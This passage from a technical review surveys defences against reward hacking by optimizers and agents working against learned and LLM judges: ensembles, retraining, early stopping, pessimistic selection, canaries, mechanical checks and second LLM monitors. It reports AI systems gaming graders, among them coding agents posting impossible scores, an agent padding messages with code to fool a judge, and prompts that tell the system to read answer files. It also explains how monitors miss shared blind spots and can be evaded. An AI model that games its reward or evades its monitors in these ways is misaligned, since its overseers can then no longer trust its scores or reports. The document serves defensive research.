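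The best-of-n tests used up to 12,500 draws. With clean labels, the ensembles' final true score was up to about 30% higher than a single grader's, and with noisy labels it was up to about 75% higher. The plain average still overoptimized with noisy labels, but the other two methods did not. In reinforcement learning, those two methods reduced overoptimization on their own and prevented it when combined with a small KL penalty. A single grader needed a penalty 20 times as large to prevent it, which noticeably lowered performance.

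*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) reported less encouraging results with human preference data. It compared ensembles of graders built from one pretrained model with ensembles of graders that had each been pretrained separately. On a summarization task, as judged by a larger reward model, best-of-n beat the starting model 85.3% of the time with a single grader, 87.3% with the ensemble that shared pretraining, and 90% with the separately pretrained ensemble.

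Reinforcement learning still exploited weaknesses that all five members shared. An assistant trained for helpfulness began formatting about half its answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summarizers trained for quality doubled the length of their summaries, while those trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter ones and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the graders all extrapolated in the same wrong way when outputs no longer resembled the graders' training data.

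Coste and colleagues' setup may have favoured ensembles. Their graders learned from the same model that later judged the results, so many of the remaining errors probably came from random seeds and reversed labels, which averaging can reduce.

Newer work also finds that ensembles can fail late in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found that several evaluators gave a smoother reward than one, but when training was extended, the reward kept rising while accuracy on school math problems fell.

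### Why a shared blind spot survives

Suppose the news site adds four judges. If only the original one overrates summaries that claim to cover all the main points, such a summary gets one ten and four fours, for an average of 5.2. Most honest summaries score higher. If all five judges overrate such summaries in the same way, the average is still ten.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this in general terms. If *J* judges have errors of variance *σ²* and an average correlation of *ρ* between them, the variance of the average error is

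σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

Averaging four judges with independent errors cuts the error variance to a quarter. In an audit of real reward models, four judges reduced it only as much as about 1.5 independent ones would. This implies a correlation of about 0.56 between the judges' errors, at which even an unlimited number of judges would match only 1.8 independent ones. The audit may understate the ensemble's value because it used another learned judge's scores as the true scores, and that judge's mistakes look like errors shared by all the others.

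These numbers can inform query limits. Afrin and Shihab show that if the judges have no constant bias and their errors have Gaussian-like tails, the winner of *K* candidates is overrated by at most √(2v ln K) on average, where *v* measures the spread of the combined error (its variance, if the errors are Gaussian). Dividing *v* by 1.5 allows *K* to grow to K^1.5 under the same limit on overrating. A search limited to 1,000 candidates could then have about 32,000, while four independent judges would raise the limit from 1,000 to a trillion.

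Looking for outputs on which judges disagree can't reveal the errors they all share. If five judges all give a summary a ten, it may deserve a ten or it may deserve a four. The judges' scores are the same in both cases, so only an outside check can tell them apart. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a related result about ensembles of similarly trained graders. As the ensemble grows, the optimized model's true score approaches what it would be if the model were optimized against the graders' average opinion. If that opinion is biased, adding graders reproduces the bias more closely instead of removing it.

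*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) shows that judges from different companies can make many of the same mistakes. Two models were trained to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know", with an LLM judge deciding which answers earned a reward. Strict judges rejected most correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The training questions included only twelve such answers, but the models learned to refuse most questions about former capitals. A majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve, and the two models then refused 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known. Although these judges were too strict rather than too lenient, their shared mistakes still made the vote fail.

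Agreement between two judges is also weak evidence that their verdict is right. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of cheating by AI agents, two LLM judges agreed on 93.6% of runs. Human annotators checked a small set of mostly difficult cases. The judges agreed on 23 of these, and their verdict matched the human one in only 18.

### Repairing or replacing the grader

*Adversarial training* means finding outputs that fool the grader, labeling them correctly and adding them to its training data. This removes known blind spots but may leave others. When Lyu and colleagues blocked an exploited pattern, the model soon found another. Fine-tuning can also create blind spots, as it did for one of their judges.

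A developer can also use the optimizer to find the examples. About three in 300 ordinary summaries from the news site would contain the misleading closing sentence, but nearly all of those selected by a long search would. Labelling a few dozen of those selected summaries would therefore expose the problem quickly, and the site could retrain the judge on them. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes WebRL, which trains its reward model on the agent's own recent behaviour in this way. The survey still calls robustness under sustained optimization an open problem. Each round also needs new labels, and if another LLM supplies them, the judge may learn to miss the same problems that LLM misses.

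A small change in a judge's output format can improve its accuracy. Wahi rewrote a code judge's scoring guide over four rounds, but the judge's agreement with the reference ratings did not improve. Having the judge write its reasons before its score raised exact agreement from 23 to 28 of 54 code directories. Nobody has shown that this judge is also harder to exploit, since the test involved no search against it.

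For short factual answers, developers may not need a judge. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model and, if at least 20 agreed, used that answer as the key. Models trained this way scored within 0.2 points out of 100 of those trained on the real answer key, averaged over six combinations of model and dataset. They refused only about one in ten of the former capitals. Because the key is fixed before training, persuasive wording can't raise an answer's score. But the method did 3.4 points worse than the real key in the one combination where the model was overconfident, so choosing the cut-off for agreement takes some labelled data. The method also doesn't suit essays or summaries, where no two answers match.

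### Stopping earlier and selecting less aggressively

*Early stopping* means checking the true score at intervals and keeping the version of the model from before that score fell. It limits the damage from any error that the true-score check detects. In Plesner and colleagues' run with a small LLM judge, early stopping would have preserved about five points, but the model would still have ended almost 20 points below the one trained with real tests.

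The main drawback is the amount of human grading required. On the news site, editors could easily show that best-of-100 is worse than best-of-eight by grading 20 summaries from each setting. Showing that best-of-16 is slightly worse than best-of-eight would take about 450 from each. If developers consult the editors too often, the search also starts to fit the editors' particular sample, which is the problem the Ladder addresses.

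*Pessimistic selection* avoids relying too heavily on very high scores. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proposes InferenceTimePessimism, which limits how far selection can raise the probability of rare outputs. It does this by penalizing the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the square of the ratio between an output's new and old probabilities. This penalizes making a few outputs far more likely much more strongly than KL divergence does. The resulting rule weights each output in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold, and gives no weight to outputs that score below it.

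With a threshold of eight, the news site would always accept a summary marked ten, accept a nine half the time, and reject everything else, publishing the first summary it accepted. About 9% of the published summaries would be undeserved tens, and the editor would give the published summaries an average mark of about 8.5. Allowing more draws wouldn't change those figures, whereas best-of-500 would publish almost only undeserved tens. In the paper's experiments, best-of-n also got worse with more computation, while the pessimistic method did not.

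The threshold is hard to choose. With a threshold of nine, the news site would accept only tens, and the editor's average would fall to four. The method also assumes independent draws from a fixed model, which an LLM optimizer doesn't provide.

Using the lowest score in an ensemble is another form of pessimism. Afrin and Shihab compared this rule with several others for choosing among 32 answers to mathematics problems, with scores from five reward models. None of the rules was clearly better than the average. The model writing the answers was correct in only 3% of attempts, so the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

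*Query limits* do little against errors with Gaussian-like tails. Cutting a search from 10,000 candidates to 100 lowers Afrin and Shihab's bound on overrating by only 29%. A limit helps much more against a rare blind spot. If one candidate in 10,000 falls in it, the same cut reduces the chance of finding it from 63% to 1%. Afrin and Shihab extend their bound to searches that react to earlier scores, but only if the grader's errors still satisfy the same assumptions given all the earlier candidates and scores. A proposer that has learned what the judge overrates would break that condition.

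*Coarser feedback* gives the search less to learn from. Wahi's optimizer never sees the held-out cases, and the program that runs it reads only their overall pass rate. It also limits each revision to three attempts, and normally to two edited instructions and one new example. Wahi did not measure the effect of these limits separately.

### Letting mechanical checks overrule the LLM

Wahi argues that an LLM judge should advise and that fixed rules should have the final say. In the resulting system, PROCTOR, one LLM diagnoses failures, a second drafts changes to the prompt, and a third, the Teacher, reviews them. None of the three can apply a change. The coordinating agent that applies changes has to follow rules arranged in five layers:

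1. The system under test runs in a clean workspace without file tools, so it can't read old results or answer keys.
2. The three LLMs have no tools and see only what the coordinator gives them.
3. Before the Teacher sees a change, simple checks reject it if it makes too many edits, adds too many examples, tells the system to read files or run commands, or breaks the prompt's required format. The Teacher can't reverse such a rejection.
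4. The coordinator sets aside some test cases at the start and never shows them to the other LLMs.
5. Each set of cases includes a *canary*, a case that no honest agent can pass. A perfect score triggers an audit.

A change that passes these checks stays only if the training pass rate doesn't fall when the coordinator runs the cases again. Over about fifty rounds of optimization, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals:

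| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| The new prompt lowered the pass rate | 6 |
| It told the system to read files or run commands | 3 |
| It added too many examples | 2 |
| It replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder | 1 |
| The system passed an impossible case | 1 |

This tally somewhat overstates what the rules caught. A human audit rather than a rule caught the placeholder prompt, and the impossible case was the accidental one that inspired the canaries. The two changes with too many examples may have followed the optimizer's instructions, which allowed three examples while the check allowed one. The remaining nine rejections clearly show the rules working as intended.

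Six of those nine depended on rerunning the cases. LLM judges help score many of the cases, so this final check is less mechanical than it seems. None of the simple checks tests for a prompt that inserts a judge's favourite phrases. Wahi lists three of the eleven kinds of failure as having no mechanical solution, including judges that reject sound explanations because they use the wrong words.

The scan for forbidden instructions catches only wording that someone anticipated, and an agent that copied answers could fail the canary on purpose. The clean workspace also caused timeouts, because some prompts still told the system to open a file, which it kept trying to do without file tools.

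These protections take very little computing. In a run with 100 cases, diagnosing, drafting and reviewing used about 15,000 tokens, while running the cases used about 45 million. The simple checks use almost no computing, so it makes sense to run them first.

### Adding a second LLM check

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) tested a second LLM as a guard in an evolutionary search. In the paper's system, Vesper, coding agents write programs and an ordinary program scores them. Another agent then reads each program and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scorer. Programs that it flags can't become parents, so later programs don't inherit the exploit.

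The task was to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. The circles' total area can't exceed 1, so the sum of their radii can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. Without the check, the stronger of two models, GPT-5.2-Codex, produced programs that scored more than ten billion. With the check, the reviewing agent flagged 8% of the stronger model's programs in one setup and 17% in another, and no impossible score got through. It flagged none of the weaker model's programs.

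But the best valid result did not improve. The table shows the higher score from two runs. For the runs without the check, the researchers discarded scores above 3 afterwards.

| Model | Agents could read past attempts | With check | Without check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | no | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | yes | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | no | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
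| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | yes | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

Because every run had the same token budget, adding the check reduced the number of programs by about a quarter with the stronger model. On this task, one line of code that rejects any score above 3 would probably have been a better guard. An LLM reviewer makes more sense when exploits produce believable scores, but two runs per setup on one problem don't show how well it would do in those cases.

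*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that use simulated phone apps, gives an example of a second check fixing an exploit. Its verifier checks details such as email addresses for an exact match and uses an LLM judge only for free text. On 450 hand-labelled runs, 99% of those the verifier passed were correct, compared with 53% for an LLM judge alone.

When Froger and colleagues used the verifier as a reward in reinforcement learning, the agent still found a weakness. In search tasks, the verifier checked only the agent's final message, so the result depended heavily on the LLM judge. The agent learned to fill its message with increasingly complex strings of code, which led the judge to accept wrong answers. The researchers added a separate check on the message's style and report that it stopped this exploit and prevented further reward hacking. They give no figures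 for the effect of this check and don't say how long the later training lasted.

A second check becomes part of the grader whenever its verdict affects which proposals survive, because the search must then find one that passes both. Suppose one proposal in 100 fools the first judge. If the second check independently misses a tenth of those, one proposal in 1,000 fools both, and a 95% chance of finding one takes about 3,000 proposals instead of 300. If the second check misses 80% of them because it has similar blind spots, the same chance takes only about 375 proposals.

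The second check is therefore most useful when it is a different kind of check from the first, such as one that examines the program's code instead of its output, or one that compares exact values. If developers use it only to audit finished results, its verdicts can't influence the search. Gabor and colleagues' results suggest that LLM judges can do these audits well on clearly specified coding problems.

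The cut-off for flagging an answer also matters. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) has LLM judges score suspected cheating from 0 to 10, and sets a separate cut-off for each judge and environment so that the judge wrongly flags 5% of honest answers. In a search, a false alarm usually discards only one candidate, so developers can use a stricter cut-off than they could if a person had to read every alarm.

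### Costs and tests compared

| Measure | Errors it addresses | Main cost | Tested with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | random errors and blind spots that members don't share | extra graders to train and run | best-of-n, reinforcement learning |
| Retraining on optimized outputs | blind spots the search has already found | new labels each round | reinforcement learning |
| Early stopping | any error visible in the true score | human grading during the search | best-of-n, reinforcement learning |
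| Pessimistic selection | rare outputs with undeserved high scores | choosing how strict to be | best-of-n |
| Query limits | rare blind spots | improvements the search never reaches | LLM optimizers, but not separately |
| Coarser feedback | overfitting to the test tasks | slower search | LLM optimizers |
| Clean workspaces, mechanical checks and canaries | harness faults and copied answers | little computing, but regular upkeep | LLM optimizers |
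| Second LLM check | blind spots that the first grader has and the second lacks | fewer candidates for the same budget | LLM optimizers, reinforcement learning |

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) built an ensemble with less compute by giving one reward model three separate outputs. This got similar results to three full models, with one pass through the training data instead of three. But members that share most of their network are likely to make the same mistakes, since Eisenstein and colleagues found that graders with the same pretraining do.

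The measures tested with LLM optimizers mostly protect the software around the grader, while the best evidence for improving the grader itself comes from experiments with best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Neither Wahi nor Ishibashi and colleagues measured how many more queries an LLM judge could receive before the true score began to fall.
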